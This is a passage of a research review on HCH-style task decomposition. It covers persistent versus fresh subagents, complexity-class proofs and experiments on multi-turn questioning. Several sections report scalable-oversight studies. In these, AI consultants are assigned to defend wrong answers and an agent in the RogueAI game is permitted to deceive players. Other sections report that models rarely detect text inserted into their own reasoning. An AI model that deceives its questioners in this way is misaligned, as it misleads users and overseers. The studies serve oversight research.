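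Models react differently to text they didn't write. Asvin G. and Lindsey (2026), in *From Simulation to Enaction*, measured how uncertain models were about the next word as they read various answers to the same prompts. Each of five large chat models was least uncertain when reading its own answers. Across the models studied, entropy, a standard measure of uncertainty, was three to four times lower on a model's own text than on other text, although models with about two billion parameters hardly showed the difference. They conclude that a model behaves differently after inserted text than it does naturally.

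A model may not recognise an insertion well enough to report it. Wang, Mahajan and colleagues (2026), in *Prefill Awareness in Large Language Models*, asked models for simple preferences, such as indie games or blockbusters, and kept the questions that a model always answered the same way. They then inserted text arguing for the opposite choice into the model's own turn. When they put the insertion in the model's reasoning and asked afterwards whether any of the text was foreign, Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.5 caught about 35 per cent of the insertions and never flagged its own text. That is a balanced accuracy of 67.6 per cent, where guessing would give 50. With the most helpful prompting, it caught 95 per cent of the insertions.

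Claude Opus 4.5 also returned to its usual preference, or at least moved away from the inserted one, in 48.6 per cent of cases, often without identifying the text as foreign. Unfamiliar style mainly affected whether models detected an insertion, while a clash with their preferences mainly affected whether they resisted it. When Wang and colleagues only asked models to continue altered conversations, they almost never mentioned the change.

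Reasoning models are little better at detecting changes to their own chains of thought, the reasoning they write before answering. In *Can Reasoning Models Detect Changes to their Chains of Thought?*, Napa, Singh and colleagues (2026) warned four open models that their reasoning might have been altered, and altered it half the time. Accuracy was usually only a little above chance, even when the second half of the reasoning was missing, and the models did no better on their own reasoning than on another model's. When told that a step had changed and asked which one, the models found an irrelevant inserted step in 42.5 to 89.5 per cent of cases, but a reworded or deleted step in fewer than one case in ten.

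A subagent may not recognise that her notes have been edited, even if H asks her whether anything looks wrong. In *Sleight of Word Benchmark*, Cetoli (2026) replaced every "the" in a model's answer with an unrelated word such as "scarf" while the model was still writing. Across 19 open models, the models remarked on the odd word in between 1 and 46 per cent of answers, but said that somebody had substituted it in fewer than one in a thousand. They more often put it down to a typo, a joke of their own or a mistake in the user's question. A subagent with altered notes may therefore give H a plausible account of a choice the subagent never made.

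### Whether the model follows it

An edit can have its intended effect without the model noticing, and a bad edit can be harmless if the model recovers. *Are Reasoning LLMs Robust to Interventions on Their Chain-of-Thought?* (von Recum, Girrbach and Akata, 2026) used problems that nine open reasoning models had all solved. The researchers inserted false facts, wrong steps, random characters or Wikipedia paragraphs partway through each model's reasoning, then let it continue. Most models still reached the right answer in most cases, often after writing something like "Wait" and checking the last step. Recovery took extra work, and inserting a Wikipedia paragraph more than tripled the average length of the reasoning.

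Accuracy dropped most consistently when another model paraphrased the reasoning so far. The paraphrase kept the meaning but removed many expressions of doubt, and the original model then continued in the same confident style. About 8 per cent of its next sentences expressed doubt, compared with 15 per cent in unaltered reasoning. A worker who tidies a subagent's notes could make the subagent less accurate in the same way, even if the meaning of the notes stays the same.

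Von Recum and colleagues also had models continue each other's altered reasoning. A strong model, QwQ-32B, reached the right answer on 97.1 per cent of problems when continuing the reasoning of a model with 1.5 billion parameters, and on 99.3 per cent when continuing its own. The small model managed about 67 per cent when continuing QwQ-32B's reasoning, and about 65 per cent on its own. Accuracy depended far more on the ability of the model continuing the reasoning than on that of the model that wrote it, which is encouraging for a tree in which a different copy of H continues from the notes each time.

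Models that don't reason before answering are much worse at correcting errors in their own text than in a user's message. *Self-Correction Bench* (Tsui, 2025) tested 14 such models on the same errors, placed either in the user's message or in the model's own answer. The average "blind spot" was 64.5 per cent, so a model that corrected 80 per cent of errors in the user's message would correct only about 28 per cent of them in its own answer. Adding "Wait" after the error reduced the blind spot by 89.3 per cent, so the models could mostly correct these errors when prompted.

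These results could suggest that H should delete mistakes from a subagent's notes, and some evidence supports this. *The Illusion of Diminishing Returns* (2025) reports that models make more errors when their history contains their own earlier errors, and that a model did better when it could see only its most recent turns. Hiding old turns suits only tasks in which they no longer matter. It may also be unnecessary when models reason before answering. According to *Context Injection and Long-Horizon Reliability* (2026), earlier work found that past errors led to more errors in models of every size tested, but not when the models reasoned first.

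But deleting a mistake from the notes doesn't undo its consequences. In *Cleaning an Agent's History Hurts When the World Still Holds the Error*, Pakhomov, Pang and colleagues (2026) stopped AI agents that were filling in a plan, such as a week of meals, after they had saved a wrong entry. Another model then took over. The wrong entry was always still in the plan, but the version of the notes varied. The researchers measured how many of the next few entries that needed work were right at the end.

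| Change to the notes | Entries right at the end | Comparison |
|---|---|---|
| Added a note that named the error and gave the correct value | 66% | 51% with an uninformative note of the same length |
| Rewrote the agent's action as if it had saved the correct value | 44% | 50% with the original notes |

Both versions of the notes contained the correct value, but only the added note showed that somebody still had to put it into the plan. The comparison is imperfect because the added note also came from the user and left the error visible, whereas the rewritten action appeared to be the agent's own and hid the error.

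The bathtub tree has the same weakness. If H changes 0.43 to 0.34 in the notes for the litre question but leaves the reply at 1,395, the next worker sees the right volume beside a finished answer and has little reason to repeat the division. If H marks the reply as stale, she knows the work isn't done, and if H also keeps the old volume with the correction next to it, she can see why.

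## What follow-up questions add in principle

Even in weak HCH, H can imitate a follow-up question. She writes out her earlier exchange with a subagent, adds the new question, and sends everything to a new subagent, who replies as if she had been there from the start. If the new subagent always replies as the old one would have, H learns nothing more by keeping the old one, though it saves her some writing.

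### A new copy with the whole transcript

Let *T* be the transcript of a conversation, containing all of H's messages and the subagent's replies so far. Suppose *T* determines the subagent's state. Her reply to H's next message *m* then depends only on *T* and *m*. A new copy given *T* and *m* knows the same things and thinks in the same way, so she gives the same reply. The same argument applies to each later message, with the transcript extended to include the previous exchange.

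The football-field dialogue fits this argument. A new copy who reads the first question and its answer responds to the soccer question with 7,140 square metres, as @2 did.

The transcript *T* determines the subagent's state only if she keeps no private notes and has made no random choices that are missing from it. H also needs the transcript to be short enough to send. Random choices are harmless if the transcript includes them. If a subagent tosses a coin and reports the result, a new copy reads that result and is exactly as likely as the original to give any particular next reply.

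A chat model that keeps only the conversation meets these conditions as long as the conversation fits in its context window, the longest text it can read at once. People, and models that keep notes, may not meet them.

### Notes that H cannot see

In Hangman, a host thinks of a secret word and a player guesses its letters. Baldelli, Zouaq and colleagues (2026) prove in *LLMs Can't Play Hangman* that a host who remembers only the public conversation cannot both keep the word secret and answer every guess consistently.

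Suppose the pattern so far is "_a_e", which fits both "cake" and "lane", and the player now guesses K. A host who thought of "cake" has to say yes, and one who thought of "lane" has to say no. A newcomer who has only the transcript can't tell these cases apart, so she is equally likely to say yes in both and can't be reliably right in both.

The proof assumes that the newcomer can't work out which word the host chose. But if H always behaves the same way in the same state, a new copy of her can work it out. If H thinks of "cake" every time she is asked to host a game, a new copy who reads the opening message will think of "cake" too and answer correctly from then on. In principle, private notes matter only when they record something a new copy could not reproduce, such as a random choice. Any other notes just save her the work of reproducing what they record.

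Baldelli and colleagues tested four open models as Hangman hosts, using the kind of branching that strong HCH allows. After four turns they split each game into branches. In one, the model had to reveal its word, and in the others it had to say whether the word was a particular candidate that fitted the clues. A model passed if it confirmed its own word and no other. With only the transcript, the models passed in 2 to 12 per cent of games. When they kept all their hidden reasoning from earlier turns, they passed in 82 to 98 per cent. When a fixed procedure made them rewrite short private notes every turn instead, they passed in 76 to 100 per cent, and the notes took up about a tenth of the space of the full reasoning. Playing a patient with a secret illness was harder, and one model passed only 18 per cent of the time even with such notes.

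In HCH there is usually no reason for secrecy, so H can ask each subagent to return her notes with her answer, which makes them part of the transcript. But the notes can include pointers to the subagent's own helpers, which no one else can use in weak HCH. A new copy who wants to ask about the length of the football field has to find a new helper and repeat that conversation too.

### Long transcripts and hidden choices

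Returning all the notes makes the transcript longer, so it may no longer fit into one message. This happens quickly if the designers keep messages very short for safety. Under the stricter of Christiano's two limits, about ten words, H could hardly send one earlier question and its reply. A persistent subagent can receive the same conversation ten words at a time and remember all of it.

Hidden random choices cause a different problem. Suppose H asks a subagent how many dimes fill a bathtub. The subagent picks one of five approaches at random and reports only the total. H then asks how sure she is about the volume of a dime. A new copy of the subagent, given the transcript, might pick an approach based on weight and never estimate the volume. She could still give a sensible reply, but it would describe her own estimate and not the one H received.

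If the subagent is a computer program, H can prevent this by putting a random number in her first question and telling the subagent to base every random choice on it. The transcript then contains everything a new copy needs to make the same choices. People cannot follow such an instruction exactly, because they can't control much of the variation in what they think of.

### The price of starting again

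Even when a new copy would give the same replies, using one costs more. Suppose H has 20 exchanges with a subagent and each takes 500 tokens, where a token is a word or part of a word. If the subagent persists, H sends each exchange once, for a total of 10,000 tokens. If H uses a new copy every time, she has to process 500 tokens on the first turn, 1,000 on the second and 10,000 on the twentieth:

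500 × (1 + 2 + … + 20) = 105,000

For *n* exchanges of equal length, starting again each time takes (*n* + 1)/2 times as much work as continuing with the same subagent. That is 10.5 times as much for 20 exchanges and 50.5 times for 100.

Repeated thinking can take far more work than repeated reading. Suppose nobody sends notes, so a new copy has to redo her predecessor's work before she can answer. Suppose also that each exchange between H and her subagent leads to one exchange between the subagent and a helper, and one between that helper and a helper of her own. To answer H's fifth question, a new subagent has to redo the first four, and for each of them she needs a new helper who goes through the same process.

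| Who answers | Exchanges if everyone persists | Exchanges if everyone starts again |
|---|---|---|
| H's subagent | 20 | 210 |
| The subagent's helper | 20 | 1,540 |
| That helper's own helper | 20 | 8,855 |

Ought's cache would prevent most of this, because the repeated workspaces are identical. But a cache of every workspace and its response contains the same information as a set of snapshots, so the system would in effect be keeping the subagents.

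### A list longer than any message

Follow-up questions let H store more than fits in one workspace, even when messages can't contain pointers. Suppose each message and each workspace has room for one name and a short instruction, and H wants to store a list of 1,000 names. She can use a chain of subagents, each of which remembers one name and has a pointer to one child, who is responsible for the rest of the list.

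To read the fifth name, H asks the first subagent for it. The first subagent asks her child for the fourth name in the child's part of the list, the child asks her own child for the third, and so on. The fifth subagent replies with her own name, and the subagents above her pass it back up to H.

Adding a name to the front of the list is slow if messages cannot contain pointers. H can create a new subagent to remember the name, but cannot tell her where the old list is. Instead, H sends the new name to the first subagent, who keeps it and passes her old name to her child. Each subagent down the list does the same, until the last one creates a new child to hold her old name. For a list of *n* names, this takes about *n* messages.

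If messages can contain pointers, H can add Zoe to the list by creating a new subagent and telling her, "Remember Zoe. The rest of the list is at @1." This takes one message, however long the list is. H's old pointer still leads to the list without Zoe, and the two versions share the other 1,000 names.

H can use a faster arrangement than a chain, even without pointers in messages. If every subagent has two children and divides the names evenly between them, a new name passes through only one subagent at each level.

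| Names already stored | Chain, no pointers in messages | Two children each, no pointers in messages | Chain, with pointers in messages |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1,000 | about 1,000 messages | about 10 | 1 |
| 1,000,000 | about 1,000,000 messages | about 20 | 1 |

Follow-up questions alone therefore give H a memory larger than any workspace, and a clever arrangement makes it fairly quick. But H still cannot give the list to another subagent without pointers in messages. If she wants another subagent to sort it, she has to relay every name herself.

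### How much weak HCH can compute

Complexity theory offers a way to compare weak and strong HCH more generally. It sorts problems into classes by the time or memory a computer needs to solve them as the question gets longer. Geoffrey Irving and colleagues first used these classes to compare alignment schemes in their work on debate, in which two AI systems argue in front of a human judge. Hubinger extended the method to HCH in *Alignment proposals and complexity classes*. For a question of length *n*, the classes that matter here are:

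| Class | Yes-or-no problems that a computer can always solve |
|---|---|
| P | in a number of steps polynomial in *n*, such as *n*² or *n*³ |
| PSPACE | with an amount of memory polynomial in *n*, however long it takes |
| EXP | in at most 2 to the power of some polynomial in *n* steps |
| R | in some finite number of steps, with no limit on time or memory |

Each class contains the ones above it. R is the class of all decidable problems.

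Hubinger treats H as a polynomial-time algorithm that gets immediate answers from a model. He assumes training can produce an optimal model, however much computation that model needs. A scheme reaches a complexity class if, for every problem in the class, H has a strategy under which any optimal model gives the right answer.

His proofs have H simulate a Turing machine, a simple mathematical model of a computer. The machine has a tape divided into cells and a head that reads and writes one cell at a time according to fixed rules. In his original proof for weak HCH, H writes the entire tape into a question, carries out one step of the machine, and asks a copy to continue from there. The tape has to fit into a message of polynomial length, so this strategy can solve only problems in PSPACE.

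A commenter pointed out a better strategy, and Hubinger, who was already working on a similar one, agreed that it raises weak HCH to at least EXP. H asks about one cell at one time, for example which symbol was in cell 12 after step 5,000, so she never has to write the tape down. The copy who receives this question asks where the head was after step 4,999. If it was on another cell, cell 12 has not changed, so she asks what it contained after step 4,999. If the head was on cell 12, she asks for both the cell's symbol and the machine's state after step 4,999, then uses the rules to work out what the machine wrote.

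To find the final answer, H asks for the machine's state at a step so late that the machine must have finished. Each question leads only to questions about earlier steps, so the chain ends at step 0, where the tape contains only the original input. The step numbers are short enough to send, since even 2¹⁰⁰⁰, more steps than any real computer could carry out, has only 302 digits.

This strategy needs no memory because the copies recompute each answer every time they are asked. Copies in a huge number of branches may ask about cell 12 after step 4,999, and without a cache, other copies must work out the answer from scratch each time. Keeping the tape in a chain of subagents would avoid this repeated work.

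Hubinger's results are lower bounds, so they leave open whether weak HCH can go beyond EXP. *Recursive Models for Long-Horizon Reasoning* (Yang, Srebro and Li, 2026) gives an upper bound for language models that call themselves on sub-questions and, as in weak HCH, keep only the answers and discard the working. If each call has room for *S* symbols, where *S* is at least the length of the input, such a system can solve exactly the problems that take up to 2^*O*(*S*) steps (*O*(*S*) means at most a constant times *S*). Adding a more elaborate control program, with tools and several kinds of agent, does not raise this limit.

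With workspaces of polynomial length, weak HCH can solve exactly the problems in EXP, if H is the kind of algorithm Hubinger describes and every chain of questions ends. It can't solve more because there are only exponentially many different questions short enough to send, and H always answers the same question in the same way. An ordinary computer could therefore list all the questions and fill in the answers in exponential time.

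This result requires a deep tree. Yang and colleagues show that a tree with a fixed number of levels can do no more than one model that keeps summarising its own notes. With polynomial workspaces, that limit is PSPACE. To get all of EXP, the tree may need an exponential number of levels.

Yang and colleagues also trained small models to judge positions on a 4 × 4 Go board by searching through the possible moves. The recursive model, which handled each position in a separate call, never had more than 54 tokens in its context, while a model that wrote out the whole search as one text needed up to 16,356. The recursive model reproduced the correct search for 91.8 per cent of new positions, against 73.4 per cent for the other model. On searches longer than any in training, the figures were 38.5 and 1 per cent. The task suits one-shot answers unusually well, because a parent needs to know only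 whether a position is won or lost and so has no reason to ask follow-up questions.

### What pointers to text add

Hubinger proves that strong HCH reaches R, which is much larger than EXP. His strategy again simulates a Turing machine, but stores the tape as two linked lists, one for each side of the head. Each entry contains a symbol and a pointer to the next entry. H opens only the entries next to the head, carries out one step, and sends another copy of herself the machine's new state and pointers to the two updated lists. Her message stays short however long the tape becomes, so memory is no longer limited and strong HCH can solve any problem that a Turing machine can decide.

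The lists have the same structure as the chain of subagents who remember names, except that the entries are pieces of text. Nobody in the proof asks a subagent a second question. Each copy receives one message, carries out one step, and asks another copy to continue, so the difference between EXP and R measures what pointers to text add to weak HCH, not what dialogue adds. Debate with cross-examination, a related scheme, reaches NEXP, which lies between EXP and R.

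Ought reaches the same conclusion in a different way. A system with pointers and either recursion or iteration can run any program, and Ought sketches how one might show this by building an interpreter for the programming language Scheme on top of the tree. Ought also notes that pointers can take forms other than labels, such as arrows on a page to the previous and next pages, if the reader can turn the pages.

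*Recursive Language Models* (2025) describes a working system with something like pointers to text. It keeps a long prompt outside the model's context, as a variable in a program, so the model can look at parts of the prompt and pass them to further calls without reading the whole thing. In one set of tests, inputs ranged from about 8,000 tokens to about a million. Recursion alone cannot handle inputs like these because, as Yang and colleagues point out, splitting up the reasoning does not shorten the text that a call has to read.

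Once messages can contain pointers to text, follow-up questions cannot enlarge the class of problems the system can solve any further. If H is an algorithm, the system can write down a subagent's whole state, including her pointers, and give a new copy a pointer to the result. R also already contains every yes-or-no problem for which some algorithm always halts with the right answer. Dialogue can still reduce the work or make it easier to organise.

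Nobody appears to have published a result for follow-up questions without pointers in messages. Yang and colleagues' limit doesn't apply, because it depends on every call disappearing when it returns. A persistent subagent's reply depends on her state as well as on the question. The first subagent in the list of names has a tiny workspace, but her replies depend on all 1,000 names below her. To predict them, a computer would need a table with a row for every possible list, and lists can be any length. The Hangman proof concerns what an agent keeps between turns, but it is about guarding a secret, not which problems a tree can solve.

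The chain of names suggests that such a system would be powerful. Two chains can hold a Turing machine's tape, one for each side of the head. Suppose one subagent holds both chains and carries out one step whenever she receives an order. Between H and her is a line of 40 intermediaries, each of whom passes on two orders for every one she receives. A single message from H then produces about a trillion steps on the same tape, and no message contains a pointer. This sketch doesn't settle which class the system would reach.

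### Objections to the proofs

Commenters on *Alignment proposals and complexity classes* questioned how relevant the proofs are to real systems. One argued that these schemes, trained to their optimum, would solve problems outside P, but that nobody can build a machine that does so in practice. Real systems will therefore fall short of the optimum, so safety arguments that assume an optimal model do not cover them.

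The commenter noted that this argument assumes P does not contain all of PSPACE, which most experts believe but had not proved. The later result makes that assumption unnecessary, because EXP provably contains problems outside P. The objection is therefore stronger against the improved proof than against the original.

Another commenter replied that the proofs are still useful as a check. Researchers trust a learning algorithm more if they can prove that it would find the best policy with unlimited data and computing power, even though no one will ever run it that way. In a further reply, a commenter accepted that arguments about the optimum may not carry over to real models, but did not think this necessarily counted against the schemes. Their designers would need guarantees that also hold for imperfect models.

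The other main objection was to treating a human as a polynomial-time algorithm. Multiplying a trillion numbers is a problem in P, but no person could do it, and people can solve small cases of problems that are probably outside P. A complexity class describes how the work grows as questions get longer, whereas a person has a fixed amount of time. Hubinger answered that he had assumed what the proofs needed, and that the proofs are something like analogies that give an idea of how powerful each scheme is in theory.

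Another comment raises a more serious problem for anyone who wants to know what a tree of people could achieve. Membership in a complexity class means that a suitable algorithm exists, not that anyone can find it. For example, a program that already contains a proof of Fermat's Last Theorem can print it in a fixed amount of time. In all of Hubinger's strategies, H starts with the rules of a machine that solves her problem. She and her copies only have to follow the rules and don't need to understand what the machine is doing. One commenter preferred the original proof for debate because it resembles what debaters would really do, which is to narrow a disagreement until the judge can settle it. Hubinger's strategies lack this resemblance, since nobody expects H to work by moving symbols along a tape.

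### From no calculus to general relativity

When nobody gives H the rules of a suitable machine, she and her copies have to develop the necessary knowledge themselves. Christiano and cousin_it disagreed about whether people with one day each could do that. Christiano guessed that they could get from no calculus to general relativity if messages could contain pointers, though he said it would depend on the human. He did not say that they would need follow-up questions. Cousin_it thought one day was too short even for calculus and asked him to describe a typical day for people at different levels of the tree, but the thread ends there.

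Eliezer Yudkowsky, who has long written about the dangers of advanced AI, raised the same doubt in *Challenges to Christiano's capability amplification proposal*. He imagined agents who know only arithmetic, can learn algebra in a day, and cease to exist when the day ends, and asked how they could ever invent Hessian-free optimization, a method of training neural networks that uses second derivatives. He chose this example because no everyday comparison explains the method well enough for someone to use it in a design. An agent could tell her successor that a second derivative is like acceleration, but that would not help the successor much.

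Yudkowsky thought the agents could obviously succeed by operating a Turing machine that runs a more intelligent program. He compared them to an immortal dog trained to do this. H does the same in the complexity proofs, so the proofs do not resolve his objection. If the agents do not understand the program, their good intentions do not influence what it does.

Christiano replied that amplification could never do better than letting a human think for as long as she liked, but he did not consider this a serious limit. He expected that even people who each had little time would eventually reach good enough answers. He thought the disagreement was about how far people can divide intellectual work, and wanted to settle it by finding simple tasks on which he and Yudkowsky made different predictions. Ought's relay was an experiment of roughly this kind. Its players solved four of 40 problems, which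 gives the doubters some support, though the players were strangers who had ten minutes each.

Zhu is optimistic because he thinks large insights consist of long chains of small ones. He supposes that somebody with an IQ of 180 who knew only arithmetic could prove Fermat's Last Theorem in 2,000 years. If each 20-point drop in IQ makes progress 100 times slower, somebody with an IQ of 120 would need 2,000 × 100³ years, or two billion. HCH can supply that many years of thinking, but the calculation is about people who keep thinking and retain what they learn. cousin_it and Yudkowsky doubt that a series of one-day workers can do the same.

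A similar dispute concerns intuition. *can hch epistemically dominate ramanujan* asks whether people who explain each step in words could reproduce the insights of Srinivasa Ramanujan, an Indian mathematician famous for results that seemed to come from nowhere. The post accepts that they could check his results, as later mathematicians have done for most of them, but doubts that they would have found them. One reply argued that the stories about him exaggerate. Ramanujan is said to have known at once that the answer to a certain puzzle was a continued fraction, but an experienced mathematician could see within about a minute that the puzzle reduces to a well-known equation that immediately suggests continued fractions. He had also written down that 1729 is the smallest number that is the sum of two cubes in two different ways, years before he mentioned it to a colleague in a hospital room.

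This makes Ramanujan's ability less mysterious but does not help workers who each have only one day. According to the same reply, people see such connections quickly after hundreds or thousands of hours in one area of mathematics. The difficulty is then that nobody in the tree has that much experience, rather than that HCH lacks a genius. Another reply suggested that HCH could study a theorem-proving program that reasons like Ramanujan, work out why it succeeds, and copy its methods. That might take far more work than running the program, since HCH might first have to develop a new theory of how to reason about unproved mathematics.

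Zhu expected the shared memory in his version of strong HCH to solve his rocket example, in which H knows no calculus. Such a memory can hold textbooks, worked examples and lists of mistakes to avoid, and pointers to text can make the same material available. But each worker still has only one day to learn calculus from it.

Follow-up questions let a subagent build up skill through practice, which neither kind of memory does. If she persists and has a day for each message, then after 100 messages, each with a calculus exercise, she has studied calculus for 100 days. H can then take a snapshot of her and reuse it for every part of the rocket that needs calculus, without training anyone else. Reading a record of her 100 solved exercises would not make someone else fluent, so her written replies do not fully determine her state, contrary to the transcript argument.

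This works only if the system can store the subagent herself. If each message goes to a different worker who reads the record, as Ought proposes for human participants, the hundredth worker still has only one day to learn calculus, even with notes from the previous 99.

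## What experiments show about questioning a helper over many turns

Nobody has run strong HCH. The closest experiments are conversations with a single helper, usually a language model or a person who knows more than the questioner. They show whether follow-up questions let someone get the truth from a helper who may be wrong, and whether a helper's answers stay reliable as the conversation gets longer. In HCH, the questioner and helper would be copies of the same H, so these experiments can't show how well H would understand herself.

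### Non-experts with an unreliable assistant

In *Measuring Progress on Scalable Oversight for Large Language Models*, Bowman, Hyun and colleagues (2022) had people answer hard multiple-choice questions while chatting with a language model. They chose tasks at which the model was better than the participants but worse than experts, a design called sandwiching. Some questions came from MMLU, a collection of exam questions in specialised subjects. Others came from QuALITY, a reading test about stories of roughly 5,000 words. Participants had only five minutes for each QuALITY question.

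| Who answered | Exam questions right | Story questions right |
|---|---|---|
| Participants alone | 57.2% | 48.6% |
| Model, asked directly | 57.2% | 59.2% |
| Model, best of 20 attempts at written reasoning | 65.6% | 66.9% |
| Participants who could question the model | 75.4% | 76.8% |
| Experts (published estimates) | 90.0% | 93.5% |

Participants took an average of 10.9 turns per exam question. About twice per exam question, they pressed a reset button that removed the conversation from the model's context but left it on their own screen. Some asked about each answer choice as a separate true-or-false question and reset after each one, to see whether the model contradicted itself. A reset is equivalent to starting again with a new copy, as in weak HCH. Participants could not return to the middle of a conversation. Bowman and colleagues had no condition with only resets or only follow-ups,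 so either could explain the gain of about ten points over the model's best score.

During follow-ups, the model readily changed its answer when a participant corrected it. This was useful if the participant was right, but the model also accepted participants' misunderstandings. One participant preferred to ask for facts and definitions before asking the question itself, to avoid starting from a false answer.

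The results come from only four people per task, after the researchers excluded one unusually strong participant from each group. The participants also saw the right answer after every question and could learn which strategies worked, whereas H would get no such feedback. Even when the four participants' combined vote on an exam question reached the highest possible confidence, it was wrong 19 per cent of the time.

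### A helper who argues for the wrong answer

The assistant made mistakes, but nobody had told it to mislead. *Debate Helps Supervise Unreliable Experts* (Michael, Mahdi and colleagues, 2023) tested a harder case called consultancy, in which a judge who has not read a story questions a consultant who has. The consultant has to defend one of two answers, and half the time it is the wrong one. He can support his claims with short quotations that the judge knows are genuine. The judge decides when to stop, and each extra round slightly lowers the judge's score.

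Judges chose the right answer in 74 per cent of 96 consultancies, in which they questioned a human expert who had read a story, and in 84 per cent of debates, in which a second expert who had read it defended the other answer. Dishonest human consultants fooled the judges 40 per cent of the time. In 52 per cent of the consultancies that ended in a wrong judgment, the judge had failed to get the key evidence out of the consultant. Careful questioning sometimes brought such evidence out.

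The scoring rule heavily punished confident mistakes, and judges who questioned a human consultant scored worse on average than they would have by asking nothing and putting the odds at 50–50. Lack of conversation does not explain this result, since consultancies lasted four rounds on average, compared with 2.7 for debates, and consultants quoted more of the story per round than debaters did.

In other sessions, GPT-4 played the consultant. Judges were right 87 per cent of the time when it defended the wrong answer and 74 per cent when it defended the right one, perhaps because a lie they had caught was clearer evidence than an honest argument. Judges may lose this advantage as AI consultants improve. *Confirmation bias* (2025) reports that Khan and colleagues found in 2024 that judges agreed more often with stronger AI consultants and so became less accurate.

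*AI Debate Aids Assessment of Controversial Claims* (Rahman, Issaka and colleagues, 2025) repeated the comparison on claims about COVID-19, with 68 participants and GPT-4o as the consultant. Each participant first judged whether a claim was true. The consultant then argued for one side, answered the participant's questions and gave its final evidence. Over 448 sessions, accuracy fell from 61.4 to 60.0 per cent. The average hardly moved because it combines the results for participants who at first agreed with the consultant and those who did not.

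| Consultant's side | Sessions | Participants right before | Participants right after |
|---|---|---|---|
| Correct | 218 | 62% | 84% |
| Incorrect | 230 | 61% | 37% |

Participants' views moved about as far towards the consultant's when it was wrong as when it was right. Asking it questions did little to help them tell whether it was right, although they had few chances to press it on its answers.

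A subagent in strong HCH is a copy of H who wants to help, so a consultant told to mislead is a much worse helper than H would normally have. The experiments are more relevant to a subagent who has misread a definition or been corrupted by a bad input, and who now sincerely defends the wrong answer. H can ask such a subagent as many questions as she likes and still get only the evidence the subagent considers relevant.

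### More questions or a second helper

If H distrusts a subagent, the evidence so far favours bringing in somebody else over questioning the same subagent further. In the COVID-19 study, debate raised accuracy from 63.2 to 70.1 per cent, though participants also had more turns to ask questions than they had with a consultant.

Carro, Mester and colleagues (2026), in *Humans Correct Their Judgments Through Debate, but Weaker AI Models Do Not*, found a similar pattern with a newer model, Claude Opus 4.5, on little-known developments in science and technology. Human accuracy changed little after consultancy, from 51.3 to 48.8 per cent, but rose from 41.3 to 57.6 per cent after debate. The study used a fixed number of rounds and an online survey, so it bears less directly on free questioning than the 2023 result does. The researchers also tested a weaker model, Claude Sonnet 4, as the judge,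 and its accuracy was 84.4 per cent on its own and 76.6 per cent after consultancy. This setup is closer to one where a trained model, standing in for H, questions another model. Debate didn't reliably help the model judges either.

*RogueAI* (Candussio, Ballarin and colleagues, 2026) describes a game at an Italian science festival in which visitors questioned two AI agents about an incident such as a stolen password. One agent had permission to deceive. Players chose which agent to question and could ask each up to four questions. Each agent remembered its own conversation but could not see the other's. In 415 completed games, players picked the deceiver 56.6 per cent of the time, compared with 50 per cent for guessing. Those who used all eight questions did no better, at 56.4 per cent.

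Most players asked both agents nearly the same questions, which did not noticeably help. Players who accused an agent directly were right in 50.6 per cent of games, compared with 60.2 per cent for other players. Candussio and colleagues suggest that the players who made accusations had already made up their minds, and that accusing an agent gives it a chance to deny it convincingly.

The answers did contain evidence of which agent was deceptive. The deceptive agent hedged more and asked the player a question three times as often as the truthful one. A simple statistical model using only such features of style identified the deceiver in 75.6 per cent of games. The players concentrated on the facts and missed the agents' style. H might miss it too, but she could give the transcript to a new subagent who has not taken part in the conversation.

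In *Debate Helps Weak Judges Reward Stronger Models* (Elasky, Nakasako and Goyal, 2026), weaker models judged stronger models' solutions to programming and logic problems. In preliminary tests, letting the judge ask questions between rounds had no significant effect on accuracy. Adding a critic that could agree or disagree with the solution improved the judge's score by 7 to 16 points for three of five pairs of models. Almost all of this gain came from the critic's first statement, and removing the later rounds of argument made no measurable difference.

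For the other two pairs, the critic made no difference. It was no better than the judge at spotting wrong solutions, and the judge tended to summarise its objections instead of checking them. These judges could also see the whole problem and the whole solution, so the helper had no information that they lacked. Questions should matter more when the subagent has seen something that H has not, as in the story experiments. But in those experiments too, a second expert helped judges more than further questions to the first.

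*Human-LLM Deliberation as Interactive Proof* (2026) points out that a model's answers in a conversation can influence which questions come next, so any guarantee about catching its errors must hold after any sequence of questions and answers. A list of questions prepared in advance doesn't have this weakness. For example, if a subagent mentions only the length of a football field, H may check the length when the mistake is in the width.

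### The same task at once and in pieces

A helper can also get worse during a conversation without anyone trying to mislead. Laban and Hayashi (2025), in *LLMs Get Lost In Multi-Turn Conversation*, took 600 tasks that models could do from a single message and split each into pieces. In one task, the model has to work out how long Jay needs to have 60 snowballs if he makes 20 an hour and two melt every 15 minutes. In the split version, a simulated user first asks only when Jay will be ready for a snowball fight, then reveals the other facts, at most one per turn. A model that answers before it learns about the melting will say three hours, but the right answer is five.

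All 15 models did worse when the task arrived in pieces over multiple turns, with an average drop of 39 per cent. Models that received all the pieces in one message kept 95.1 per cent of their original performance, so splitting the tasks had not removed anything important. Performance fell even with only two turns. The models tended to guess missing details, offer a complete solution too early, and then keep it when later facts contradicted it.

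For two models, the researchers also tried repeating what the user had already said. The table gives average scores out of 100 on four of the six kinds of task.

| How the model received the task | GPT-4o | GPT-4o mini |
|---|---|---|
| Original instruction in one message | 93.0 | 86.8 |
| All the pieces in one message | 90.9 | 84.4 |
| One piece per turn | 59.1 | 50.4 |
| One piece per turn, with earlier pieces repeated each time | 65.3 | 61.8 |
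| One piece per turn, then all the pieces again at the end | 76.6 | 66.5 |

The second and last rows come close to a direct comparison of a fresh subagent with a resumed one. In both, the final message contains everything the model needs. The fresh subagent has read only that message, while the resumed one has also read its own earlier attempts. The resumed subagent scores 14 points lower with one model and 18 points lower with the other. It also takes more calls, one for every turn instead of one in total.

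The Hangman experiment instead favored keeping the model's earlier reasoning, because that reasoning contained the secret word. The problem about Jay's snowballs involves no such secret, and before the last message the model had written mostly premature guesses. Whether H should resume a subagent therefore depends on whether the subagent's earlier work contains something a new copy would need and could not easily recover. A half-finished proof may qualify, but a few facts that fit into one message do not.

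Most of the drop came from inconsistency. When Laban and Hayashi ran the same task ten times, scores near the top of the range fell by only 16 per cent in the split version, but the gap between good and bad runs more than doubled, to about 50 points. Removing the deliberate randomness from the models' word choice still left a gap of around 30 points. With snapshots, H could run the same conversation several times and keep the best result, provided she could identify it, as the researchers could because they had the right answers.

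### Whether newer models still lose track

The drop persists in models from 2026, though it is smaller in some. *What if LLMs Ate Their Words* (Li, Li and colleagues, 2026) tested five models on 627 split tasks of the same six kinds.

| Model | Points lost when the task arrives in pieces (out of 100) |
|---|---|
| GPT-5.6 Luna | 13.7 |
| Grok 4.5 | 16.4 |
| GPT-4o | 19.3 |
| DeepSeek V3.2 | 21.1 |
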